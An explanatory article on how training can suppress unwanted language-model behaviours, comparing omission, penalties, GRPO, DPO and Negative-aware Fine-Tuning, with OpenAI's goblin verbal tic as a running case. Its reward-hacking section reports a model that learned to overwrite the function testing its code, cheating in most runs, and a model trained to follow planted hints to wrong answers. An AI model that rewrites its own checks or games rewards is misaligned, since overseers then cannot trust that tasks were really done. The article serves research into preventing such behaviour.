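# Negative training signals for suppressing unwanted behaviour in language models

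## What it means to train a behaviour out of a model

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The further training tends to leave habits that nobody intended, such as a pet phrase, a readiness to agree with false claims, or a trick for passing a test without doing the task. Training a behaviour out of a model means changing its parameters (the numbers that determine what it writes) until the behaviour is rare or gone. Developers can try to do this by choosing what the model learns from, or by using a negative training signal, an update that directly makes a given output less likely. People who train models disagree about when the negative signal is necessary and how much damage it does.

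OpenAI faced this choice on a small scale. In November 2025, soon after the company launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins in the model's answers asked the team to count them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. That did not look alarming at the time. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became much more common, and the team found that many came from conversations with users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. This option added a standing instruction before the conversation, telling the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of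 its mentions of goblins, nearly eighty times as many per response as other answers.

The instruction was only part of the explanation. OpenAI had also trained the model in the Nerdy style, using a score meant to encourage that style, but the score favoured answers that mentioned creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets staff audited, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than answers to the same problem without those words.

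The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy instruction. OpenAI had applied the score only under that instruction, yet creature words rose by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without it. Developers also reuse a model's own answers as examples for later training, and the examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI's explanation is a loop in which the score favours playful answers, some of those answers contain goblins, goblins become more frequent, and the next round of examples teaches them again. A direct comparison of scores supports the claim that the score favoured answers with goblins. That the reused examples then reinforced the habit is a reasonable inference, but the post reports no model trained without those examples.

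OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the score that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it still tended to mention goblins, and OpenAI added a line to the model's instructions in Codex, the company's coding tool. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes the line, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". An instruction like that changes what the model writes without changing its parameters. OpenAI also published a command that deletes the line, for users who want the model to mention creatures again.

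The post reports no penalty, meaning a training signal that directly makes goblin answers less likely. OpenAI removed the cause of the habit and the examples of it, and presumably expected the habit to fade. That may have been enough, but the post gives no figures for a model trained from the start on the cleaned data. Whether a developer in this position should also penalise goblin answers depends on how training redistributes probability among possible answers.

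### How a model picks its next word

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities always add up to 1, and this total is called the probability mass. A token can gain mass only if other tokens lose some.

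Suppose a model is finishing the sentence "The crash comes from a small …" and has only three tokens to choose from. Training on an example that ends in "bug" raises the logit of "bug" by 1, say, and touches nothing else:

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bug | 2 | 66.5% | 3 | 84.4% |
| error | 1 | 24.5% | 1 | 11.4% |
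| goblin | 0 | 9.0% | 0 | 4.2% |

The example did not contain "goblin", yet the word is now less than half as likely as before. So even purely positive examples suppress other words, including ones nobody wanted to lose. "Error" was a good word here, and its probability fell by the same factor. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates this problem with the sentence "I like coffee", where training on "coffee" takes probability from "tea".

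A real training step differs from the table in that it also pushes the other logits down, each in proportion to that token's current probability. "Error" would therefore get a harder push than "goblin", and a tic that is already rare would get the weakest.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Researchers therefore work with the logarithm of this probability, the log-probability, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities and is about −10.5 for this answer. A log-probability cannot exceed zero but can fall without limit, which is one reason training that pushes it down can become unstable.

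### Learning from examples and learning from scores

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on supplied example answers, adjusting its parameters token by token to raise the log-probability of each example. Standard SFT has no way to mark an example as bad, so a developer who doesn't want goblins in the model's answers has to keep them out of the training examples.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates one or more answers to a prompt, and a scoring procedure gives each a number, the reward. The procedure may be another model trained to predict which answers people prefer, or a program that checks whether the answer is right. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reduces the update to the direction that makes the sampled output more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the output was. A positive number makes the output more likely, and a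 negative number makes it less likely. The ability to use a negative number is the main thing RL has that ordinary SFT lacks.

Many RL algorithms give every token in an answer the same credit, which helps explain how a model can learn to mention goblins. If an answer scores higher than others because it is witty and clear, and it happens to mention a goblin, the update makes that mention more likely along with the rest of the answer.

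The source of the outputs also matters. In RL, the policy is the model being trained. On-policy data is sampled from the current model, while off-policy data comes from anywhere else, such as an older version, a different model or a human writer. *Definitions & Background*, a chapter of the same textbook, notes that people who tune models on preferences often use "on-policy" more loosely, for data from the version they started with, even after training has changed the model.

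The strict sense is the useful one for suppression. Training that penalises only on-policy outputs can act only on what the model still produces, so the pressure stops once the mistakes stop. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a built-in safeguard. Training on a stored collection of old goblin answers lacks this safeguard, and a developer could keep penalising them long after the model had stopped writing anything like them. However, on-policy training can miss a behaviour that is rare in the samples but common elsewhere.

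Many RL set-ups also keep a reference model, a frozen copy from before training. The trainer compares the probabilities that the reference model and the model being trained assign to the same text, and subtracts a penalty from the reward when they differ. This is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It discourages any drift from the reference model and doesn't target particular unwanted outputs. Lambert reports that many developers now switch it off when they train models to reason.

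### Cheats and detectors

Reward hacking is a more serious version of the goblin problem. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes it as exploiting a badly specified reward to get high apparent returns while failing at the intended objective. In *Steering RL Training*, for example, researchers rewarded Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for solving programming puzzles, but left it able to overwrite the function that tested its solutions. Within about 80 to 100 training steps, the model was doing so in every run they observed, and by the end it cheated 79% of the time in their evaluation. Nobody had prompted it to cheat or shown it how. In the goblin case, the model also earned reward through a feature that OpenAI never meant to reward, but its answers may otherwise have been fine.

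A developer has to find an unwanted output before doing anything about it. A detector is any check that flags such outputs during training: a rule, a trained classifier, or another language model acting as judge. For the programming cheat, a rule can flag code that replaces the test function. Other behaviours are harder to detect. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* adds a medical conversation task that partly rewards sycophancy, and no simple rule separates flattery from deserved reassurance.

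Some mentions of goblins can be appropriate, for example in an answer about folklore. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". They propose measuring how many responses contain the pattern and how many contain it where a reader judges it unnecessary or inappropriate. A word filter can produce only the first number. In OpenAI's case, a filter on "frog" would mostly have removed good answers.

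### What to do with an unwanted output

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) judge success at removing a behaviour by whether it stops straight away, whether it stays away under further training, and whether the model keeps its other abilities. They test durability by training the model again, either on the data that caused the behaviour or on ordinary reasoning examples.

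A model can stop showing an unwanted behaviour and still fail to do the task correctly. He et al. taught Qwen3-4B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. They then lowered the probability of recorded cheating answers, while training normally on questions without hints. The share of questions on which the hint turned a right answer into the planted wrong one fell from 71.9% to 0.6%. But the model now got only 0.7% of the hinted questions right, which is worse than guessing.

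Once a detector has flagged an answer, the developer has roughly three options. One is to leave the answer out of the training data, so that no update comes from it. In RL, this means discarding the answer from the batch after the model has produced it. Another is to penalise it. The simplest penalty, as *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes it, is the SFT update with its sign reversed.

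The remaining option is to let the model learn the behaviour, but in a form that the developer can later switch off. For instance, the developer can train the model with a prompt that asks for the behaviour and then remove the prompt, hoping that the behaviour won't appear without it. The Nerdy personality is a reason for some caution, since OpenAI rewarded the style under only one prompt, yet references to goblins also appeared without that prompt. It isn't a fair test, though, because the Nerdy prompt never asked for goblins.

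People who favour penalties doubt that omission creates enough pressure. In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the blogger kalomaze objects to a ByteDance training recipe that ignores overlong answers. He argues that leaving them out creates no direct pressure against them, and that nothing filters them out once the model is deployed. Omission does lack direct pressure, but the good examples still apply some indirectly, because each one slightly lowers the probability of the alternatives, as "bug" did for "goblin". Whether that is enough probably depends on how entrenched the habit is and on whether the good examples cover the situations where it appears.

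Another disagreement is about where probability goes when a penalty removes it from an output. Zhu and colleagues show that penalising a token raises the logits of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, which seems harmless if the model's next most likely tokens are good ones. But *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that penalising an already unlikely output can shift probability from all the others to the single most likely one.

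The detector will make mistakes. When it misses a cheat, the answer still receives a reward, so training reinforces the cheating whether the developer discards flagged answers or penalises them. A false alarm wastes one good answer if the developer discards it, but teaches the model to avoid that answer if the developer penalises it.

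## How the sign of an update links supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Most training code rewards, ignores or penalises an answer by multiplying the update that would make it more likely by a positive, zero or negative weight. This weight can differ from the reward. In many current RL methods, an answer with a reward of zero gets a negative weight, so a developer who scores a cheat as zero is penalising it. Deleting the cheat from the batch would not penalise it.

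### From average reward to a weighted update

Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ answers prompt $x$ with $y$, and let $R(y)$ be the reward for that answer. RL tries to raise the average reward:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

The gradient of $J$, written $\nabla J$, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises $J$ fastest. The reward for a given answer doesn't depend on the parameters, so only the probabilities contribute:

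$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because it runs over every possible answer. But the derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, so the trainer can replace $\nabla \pi$ with $\pi\, \nabla \log \pi$:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial on policy optimisation, calls this step the log-derivative trick. It turns the sum into an average over answers that the model itself would write, and the trainer can estimate an average by sampling. With $N$ sampled answers and a step size $\eta$, the update is

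$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on answer $i$. If the weight is simply the reward, this is REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992.

SFT fits the same formula. Its update raises the log-probability of each example, so every weight is 1, and the answers come from a dataset instead of the model. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) describes most RL on language models as looking like supervised learning, except that the model being trained generates the outputs. SFT and RL therefore differ in both the weights and the source of the answers, and people often attribute to one of these differences an effect that comes from the other.

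### The weights that different methods use

In *SFT is bad RL*, Chiu compares SFT to off-policy RL in which every example, even a bad one, has a reward of 1. Chiu argues that a developer who has a real reward function should use it.

In rejection sampling, the model generates several answers, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the trainer runs SFT on the rest. Correct answers therefore have a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of 0. A developer can collect all the answers from the starting model or keep sampling from the current one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared the two methods on a small mathematics model and found little difference early in training, but sampling from the current model was clearly better later, once it had moved away from its starting point.

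The same paper introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers and scores them. It then computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses the mean reward of a group of responses to the same prompt as the baseline. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model to predict the baseline, which takes a lot of compute.

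Suppose the model answers a question eight times and is right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, which gives these weights:

| Method | Each of the 2 right answers | Each of the 6 wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejection sampling | 1 | 0 |
| REINFORCE, rewards of 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| REINFORCE, rewards of +1 and −1 | +1 | −1 |
| GRPO, rewards of 1 and 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

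GRPO's advantages, which weight each answer's update, add up to zero across the group. If all eight answers to a question are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Rejection sampling and REINFORCE have identical weights in the table, but rejection sampling usually divides the update by the number of answers it keeps, not the number it generated. Davis and Recht show that this changes how much each question counts. REINFORCE raises the average probability of success, while rejection sampling raises something close to its logarithm, which climbs steeply when the probability is small. Rejection sampling therefore gives a small improvement on a question the model gets right 1% of the time about 50 times as much weight as the same improvement on one it gets right 50% of the time. For GRPO, which roughly maximises the arcsine of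 the square root of the success probability, the ratio is about five. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer either method to plain REINFORCE.

This could be a problem when the checker is fallible. If the model passes a hard question only by occasionally cheating, rejection sampling would give those cheats unusually large updates.

### Why a baseline makes no difference on average

GRPO's subtraction of the mean looks like a substantive change, since it turns a reward of zero into a penalty. On average, it changes nothing. Suppose the trainer subtracts a constant $b$ from every reward. The extra term in the expected update is $-b$ times

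$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of a model's possible answers add up to 1 whatever its parameters are, so the gradient of their total is zero. The model therefore can't make every answer more likely at once, and an update that favours every answer equally cancels out.

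Rewards of 1 and 0 therefore push the model in the same expected direction as rewards of +1 and −1. The second scheme is $R' = 2R - 1$, where subtracting 1 has no effect on the expected update and doubling the reward doubles it. A developer could get the same expected update by keeping the original rewards and doubling the step size. Scoring failure as −1 instead of 0 adds no further deterrent on average, because the expected update depends on how an answer's reward compares with the rewards of the other answers the model might have given.

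The argument covers only a shift that applies to every answer. It doesn't cover giving a cheat −1 while an honest wrong answer keeps its 0, because that changes how the two compare.

The baseline can vary from prompt to prompt, but it must not depend on the answer whose weight it adjusts. GRPO's group mean breaks this rule slightly because it includes the answer's own reward. With $N$ answers per group, this scales the expected update by $1 - 1/N$ without changing its direction. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) describes an alternative, RLOO, which avoids this bias by comparing each answer with the average of the others. The paper also notes that dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO a biased estimate of the gradient of average reward. For large groups, that bias mostly affects the relative size of updates for different questions.

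### Dropping a cheat and scoring it zero

A small calculation shows how these choices affect an unwanted behaviour. Suppose a model has only three possible answers to a programming question. It cheats with probability 0.2, solves the problem correctly with probability 0.3, and gives an honest wrong answer with probability 0.5. The cheat and the correct answer both pass the test and get a reward of 1, while the wrong answer fails and gets 0.

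Treat each answer as having its own logit. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, give the standard result for a softmax: raising the log-probability of an answer pushes up its own logit by 1 minus its probability, and pushes down every other logit by that answer's probability. Averaging over the model's samples, the expected push on the logit of answer $i$ is

$$\pi_i\,(w_i - \bar{w})$$

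where $\bar{w}$ is the average weight, counting a dropped answer as zero. Without any treatment, the average reward is 0.5 and the push on the cheat is $0.2 \times (1 - 0.5) = +0.10$.

Suppose a detector catches every cheat. The developer can drop the cheats from the batch after computing the average reward, drop them before computing it, or keep them and change their reward. The table shows the cheat's probability after one step of size 1 and after ten such steps, with the averages recalculated at each step. The calculations leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

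| Treatment of the cheat | Expected push on its logit | Probability after 1 step | After 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (reward 1) | +0.10 | 0.230 | 0.28 |
| Dropped after the average is taken | +0.02 | 0.210 | 0.14 |
| Dropped before the average is taken | 0 | 0.205 | 0.13 |
| Kept, reward set to 0 | −0.06 | 0.190 | 0.04 |
| Kept, reward set to −1 | −0.22 | 0.156 | 0.02 |

Dropping the cheat therefore removes it from the comparison, whereas a reward of zero keeps it in the comparison, below the average of 0.3.

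It also matters whether the developer computes the average reward before or after dropping the cheats. If the developer computes it before, the cheats' undeserved rewards raise it to 0.5, so the remaining answers have weights of +0.5 if correct and −0.5 if wrong. Because wrong answers are more common, these weights sum to a negative number, and the update moves probability away from the remaining answers as a group. Some of that probability goes to the cheat. If the developer drops the cheats first, the average falls to 0.375, the remaining weights sum to zero, and the update doesn't push the cheat's logit up or down.

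Even then, the cheat's probability rises slightly in the first step, to 0.205, because the wrong answer loses more probability than the correct answer gains. Over ten steps, the correct answer gains enough probability to lower the cheat's. People who favour omission rely on this indirect suppression, which works in this example but more slowly than a penalty.

Unlike GRPO, rejection sampling has no baseline, so a discarded cheat and a wrong answer both have a weight of zero, and only the correct answer has a positive weight. If the trainer divides by the number of answers generated, the expected push on the cheat is −0.06, the same as if the cheat had received a reward of zero. Whether discarding a cheat leaves it alone or pushes it down therefore depends on what else is in the update. In GRPO, the explicit penalty on honest wrong answers offsets the downward pressure that correct answers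 would otherwise put on the cheat.

Penalising the cheat more heavily also has a small drawback here. It lowers the average reward, so honest wrong answers score better relative to that average. After one step, the wrong answer's probability is 0.435 if the cheat scores 0 and 0.462 if it scores −1.

This calculation assumes a model without shared parameters, in which the trainer can adjust one answer's logit without changing the others. A real language model computes all its answers with the same parameters. A correct program and a cheating one may share most of their text, so reinforcing the correct program could also make the cheating one more likely, and penalising the cheating program could make the correct one less likely. The signs in the table show the direction of the training signal, but a real model may respond differently.

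### When the average is a poor guide

The baseline identity holds for an average over every answer the current model could give, but an actual update uses a handful of samples. Suppose the trainer samples one answer from the three-answer model and gets the honest wrong one. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, the logits do not change. With rewards of +1 and −1, the wrong answer's logit goes down by 0.5, the correct answer's goes up by 0.3, and the cheat's goes up by 0.2 even though the cheat was not sampled. Averaged over many samples, the two schemes give the same update apart from the factor of two. But the model changes after each update, so a few unlucky early updates can alter what it samples later.

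Baselines are usually explained as a way to make estimates from a few samples less noisy. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) challenged this as a full account. It found that in simple RL problems, the noise in the gradient and the curvature of the objective don't determine how learning proceeds, although standard optimisation theory predicts that they should. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) showed that in natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each step, the noise is unbounded with or without a baseline, and the baseline helps mainly by making updates less aggressive.

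Experiments on language models also show effects that the identity alone would not predict. If there are only two possible rewards, any pair of weights for success and failure is a shifted and rescaled version of 1 and 0, so strengthening penalties relative to rewards should change only the size of the expected update for a given prompt. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Let Gains FADE* by training models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 competitive programming problems. Weakening the penalties on failed programs quickly narrowed the range of answers. Strengthening them led to fast learning at first, but reward later declined, answers became less diverse, and the changes to the output layer collapsed towards a single direction.

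Sampling noise is probably part of the reason. Another reason is that the rescaling varies with how often the model solves each problem, so changing the balance of signs also changes which problems dominate training.

The identity fails more completely off-policy. The proof needs the probabilities of the sampled answers to match the model's current probabilities, so that the sum reduces to $\nabla 1$. If the answers come from an older model, subtracting a baseline $b$ is equivalent to subtracting $b$ times an SFT update on those old answers. Raising the baseline teaches the model to avoid the old answers as a group, and lowering it teaches the model to imitate them. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) interprets Meta's AsymRE method this way. AsymRE deliberately sets the baseline below the average reward, which has the same effect as adding a term that makes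 the model imitate its older version's responses.

Cao and colleagues asked when a broad class of off-policy updates would at least leave the best possible model unchanged. They found two ways to ensure this. One is to reweight each complete answer by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that produced it. This restores the on-policy average, but the ratio is a product over all the tokens, so it is extremely noisy for long answers. The other is to use a KL penalty with one particular baseline, which they implement as the average of the stored answers' rewards after the penalty. Developers using this second method can't choose the baseline freely, because changing it may change which model the training converges to.

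Stale answers can also upset the balance between positively and negatively weighted answers. Large training runs often generate answers while updating the model, so some answers come from a version several updates old. GRPO's advantages still sum to zero, but *ASymPO* (2026) points out that an answer's contribution to the loss also depends on its log-probability under the current model. If those log-probabilities have drifted apart, the answers with positive advantages or those with negative advantages can dominate the loss and make training unstable.

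Off-policy penalties also stay strong after the behaviour has become rare. Suppose the model now cheats 0.1% of the time, and cheats have a weight of −1. In on-policy training, cheats contribute an expected push of about −0.001 to their own logit. If the developer instead trains on an old batch in which 20% of the answers are cheats, the contribution is about −0.2, which is 200 times as strong.

A fixed dataset is the extreme case, because its answers stay the same as the model changes. Suppose a dataset has one good and one bad answer to a prompt. With weights of 1 and 0, the objective reaches its maximum when the model always gives the good answer. With weights of +1 and −1, the objective is $\log \pi(\text{good}) - \log \pi(\text{bad})$, which has no maximum. Training can keep increasing it by making the bad answer less likely, even if the good answer doesn't become more likely. The two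 schemes are therefore different objectives on a fixed dataset, although they differed only in speed on-policy.

### Signed updates on pairs of answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a supervised method that applies negative weights to a fixed dataset and shrinks those weights during training. Each item in the dataset is a prompt with a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. To suppress the programming cheat, for example, a developer could pair each cheat with an honest solution.

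Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method from RL with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The model that best trades off reward against that penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. Solving this for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a standard model of human choice, the probability that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the prompt term cancels. That leaves a loss with no separate reward model in it. Write $\hat{r}(y)$ for $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the reward that the trained model's own probabilities imply for answer $y$. The loss on one pair is then

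$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}(y_w) - \hat{r}(y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The update on the pair is

$$\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat{r}(y_l) - \hat{r}(y_w)\big)\, \big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

This is again a weighted sum of log-probability gradients, with a positive weight on the chosen answer and a negative weight of equal size on the rejected one. At the start, the model and the reference model are the same, so both values of $\hat{r}$ are zero and the weights are $\pm\beta/2$. The weights shrink as the model learns to separate the pair, falling to about $\pm 0.12\beta$ when the chosen answer leads by 2 on the $\hat{r}$ scale. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without this scaling can cause the model to degenerate.

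In the three-answer example, a pair with the correct answer chosen and the cheat rejected raises the correct answer's logit, lowers the cheat's by the same amount, and leaves the honest wrong answer's unchanged. In a real model, both answers in the pair can become less likely even as the loss falls, because the loss depends only on the gap between them. This problem is known as likelihood displacement.

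### Reading supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning

If SFT and RL share a formula, it should be possible to rewrite one as the other, and *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rewrites SFT as on-policy RL. In this version, the model earns a reward only when its sample exactly matches the training example, and the reward is 1 divided by the model's probability of that example. For instance, a model that gives the example a probability of 1% would produce it about once in 100 samples, so that one success needs a weight of 100 to match the SFT update on average.

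Wu and colleagues argue that this inverse weighting makes SFT unstable and prone to memorising, because the examples to which the model assigns the lowest probability get the largest effective rewards. Their fix, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, is a one-line code change that multiplies the loss on each token by the token's current probability and treats that probability as a constant when computing the gradient.

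Five models were trained on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and tested on five benchmarks. Average accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and to 31.6% with Dynamic Fine-Tuning. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, it rose from 1.0% to 6.3% and 11.0% respectively. These large gains fit the explanation, but better mathematics scores don't show that it is correct.

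Dynamic Fine-Tuning still has only positive weights, so developers can't use it to mark an answer as bad. It may also make an entrenched habit harder to replace. If the model gives the desired alternative token a probability of 1%, ordinary SFT pushes that token's logit up by 0.99, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning pushes it up by about 0.01. But a stray "goblin" in the training examples would have little effect on a model that rarely used the word.

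### A supervised method that learns from wrong answers

*Bridging Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Math Reasoning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces Negative-aware Fine-Tuning (NFT), a supervised method that uses negative examples. NFT starts like rejection sampling. The current model, $\pi$, answers each question several times, and a checker marks the answers. Let $r_q$ be the share of answers to question $q$ that are right.

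The model's answers are a mixture of right and wrong ones, so its probabilities split into two parts:

$$\pi = r_q\, \pi^{+} + (1 - r_q)\, \pi^{-}$$

Here $\pi^{+}$ is the distribution of the model's right answers, and $\pi^{-}$ is the distribution of its wrong ones. The goal is a model that behaves like $\pi^{+}$. Rejection sampling trains towards it using only the right answers. But the old model $\pi$ is known and $r_q$ is easy to estimate, so anyone who learns $\pi^{-}$ can work out $\pi^{+}$ by subtraction. Chen and colleagues therefore define an implicit negative policy in terms of the model they are training, $\pi^{+}_\theta$:

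$$\pi^{-}_\theta = \frac{\pi - r_q\, \pi^{+}_\theta}{1 - r_q}$$

NFT trains only one network. On right answers, it raises the log-probability under $\pi^{+}_\theta$, as SFT would. On wrong answers, it raises the log-probability under $\pi^{-}_\theta$, which it can do only by lowering the answer's probability under $\pi^{+}_\theta$.

Suppose the old model is right half the time and gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.10. The new model starts with the same probability, so the formula gives an implicit negative probability of $(0.10 - 0.05)/0.5 = 0.10$. If the new model's probability falls to 0.06, the implicit probability rises to 0.14. If it falls to zero, the implicit probability reaches its maximum of 0.20, which is that answer's share of the old model's mistakes. The objective therefore has a stopping point, unlike the fixed-dataset penalty, and its push against the answer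 weakens as the answer's probability approaches zero.

To keep the method stable in practice, the trainer applies the formula to each token instead of to whole answers. It also limits the penalty when a wrong answer is becoming more likely, because the term inside the logarithm could otherwise reach zero or turn negative. Chen and colleagues found that loosening this limit, which penalised such mistakes much more heavily, made the final model worse.

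When the new model has not yet moved away from the old one, NFT gives a right answer a weight of 1 and a wrong answer a weight of $-r_q/(1 - r_q)$. Multiplying both by $\sqrt{(1 - r_q)/r_q}$, a factor that emphasises hard questions, gives

$$+\sqrt{\frac{1 - r_q}{r_q}} \quad \text{and} \quad -\sqrt{\frac{r_q}{1 - r_q}}$$

These are GRPO's advantages. With two right answers out of eight, they are +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. So in strict on-policy training, where the trainer updates the model once before sampling again, NFT's supervised loss produces the same update as GRPO, an RL algorithm. If the trainer makes several updates on the same answers, the two methods differ. GRPO cuts an answer's gradient to zero when the answer's probability has moved too far in the intended direction, while NFT adjusts the gradient gradually.

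Chen and colleagues tested NFT on two models, using 17,000 mathematics questions and about 5,000 updates. The table shows average accuracy across six benchmarks. DAPO is a refined version of GRPO.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 31.6% | 29.6% |
| Rejection sampling | 48.3% | 52.8% |
| GRPO | 49.5% | not reported |
| DAPO | 51.2% | 59.9% |
| NFT | 51.7% | 59.2% |

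Using the wrong answers added 3.4 points on the smaller model and 6.4 on the larger one. But rejection sampling alone produced about 80% of the improvement on both, and on one of the six benchmarks the smaller model scored higher with it than with NFT. Rejection sampling also made the model's outputs more uniform over time, while NFT made them more varied.

NVIDIA, where several of the researchers work, attributes the gap between supervised learning and RL to the use of negative data. The comparison doesn't fully isolate that cause, because NFT gave extra weight to hard questions and the rejection-sampling runs did not. Chen and colleagues' tests show that this weighting improves results, so some of the 3.4- and 6.4-point differences may come from the weighting rather than the penalties. The wrong answers were also ordinary mathematical mistakes, which a checker can identify reliably, and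 the researchers were not trying to remove a specific habit.

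## The case that a model must be told what is wrong

Training a model on good examples alone is simpler and cheaper than reinforcement learning (RL). In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) asked why the makers of ChatGPT had used RL anyway, and concluded that good examples leave out something a model needs. Goldberg gives a general argument from learning theory and a more specific one, taken from a talk by OpenAI's co-founder John Schulman, that imitation can train a model to make things up.

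Goldberg counts any method as RL if the model writes its own answers and something outside the model scores them. This includes rejection sampling, which discards bad answers without penalising them. An argument for RL in this broad sense is therefore not necessarily an argument for penalties.

### The argument from learning theory

A teacher who only gives demonstrations controls everything the learner finds out, so a careless or hostile one can leave out the examples that would have corrected a wrong idea. Goldberg points out that a learner who can try an answer and ask whether it is right can't be misled this way, as long as the teacher replies truthfully.

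The mathematics goes back to E. Mark Gold, who in 1967 studied a learner that sees an endless stream of examples from an unknown set and guesses the set after each one. The learner succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on the right set. Suppose the set is either all the positive whole numbers or the numbers from 1 up to some limit, and the learner has so far seen 1 to 50. If it always guesses the smallest set that fits, it will never settle if there is no limit. If it switches to guessing all the positive whole numbers and the limit is 50, no later example from the set will correct it, but a single example labelled as wrong, such as 51, would.

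*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes a simple procedure that always finds the right set when mistakes are labelled. The learner puts the candidate sets in a numbered list and guesses the first one that fits every example so far. Examples eventually rule out every wrong set listed before the right one.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, applied this framework to false statements. They treat the true statements as the unknown set and ask whether a detector can tell if a model ever produces a statement outside it. They prove this is exactly as hard as Gold's problem. For most collections of sets, a detector can't do it from true statements alone, but always can if it has also seen labelled false statements.

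However, Karbasi and colleagues also cite a result by Kleinberg and Mullainathan showing that a learner that has seen only valid statements can go on producing new valid ones forever. It can do so by keeping to a safe part of the set of valid statements. Covering the whole set without error is harder, in some cases as hard as Gold's problem.

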